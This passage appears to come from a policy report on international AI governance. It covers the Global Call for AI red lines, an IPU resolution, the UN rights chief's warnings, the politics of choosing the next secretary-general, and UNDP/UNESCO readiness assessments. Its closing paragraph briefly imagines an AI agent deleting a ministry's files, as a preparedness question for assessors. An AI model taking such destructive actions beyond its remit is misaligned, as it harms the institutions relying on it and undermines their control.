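Support for red lines, or bans on the most dangerous uses and capabilities, is broader. Campaigners launched the Global Call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and wanted governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. That November, parliamentarians meeting in Kuala Lumpur asked governments and companies to agree quickly on "the red lines that this technology cannot be allowed to cross", according to the IPU's published text. They also asked parliaments to keep domestic laws coherent with international standards. In September 2026, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men had almost unlimited power over AI and called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later he wrote to governments and frontier companies, warning that the world was "on the cusp of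 irreversible change" (The New Indian Express, *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026).

Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the choice of Guterres's successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. Low-capacity states have limited influence over that choice because the General Assembly can appoint a secretary-general only on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto.

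UNDP and UNESCO, which run many of the readiness assessments, also helped organise the IPU's webinar on extreme risks. They could add these risks to their assessments without waiting for a treaty. For example, an assessor interviewing a ministry about its broadband could also ask whom the ministry would call, at home and abroad, if an AI agent started deleting its files.
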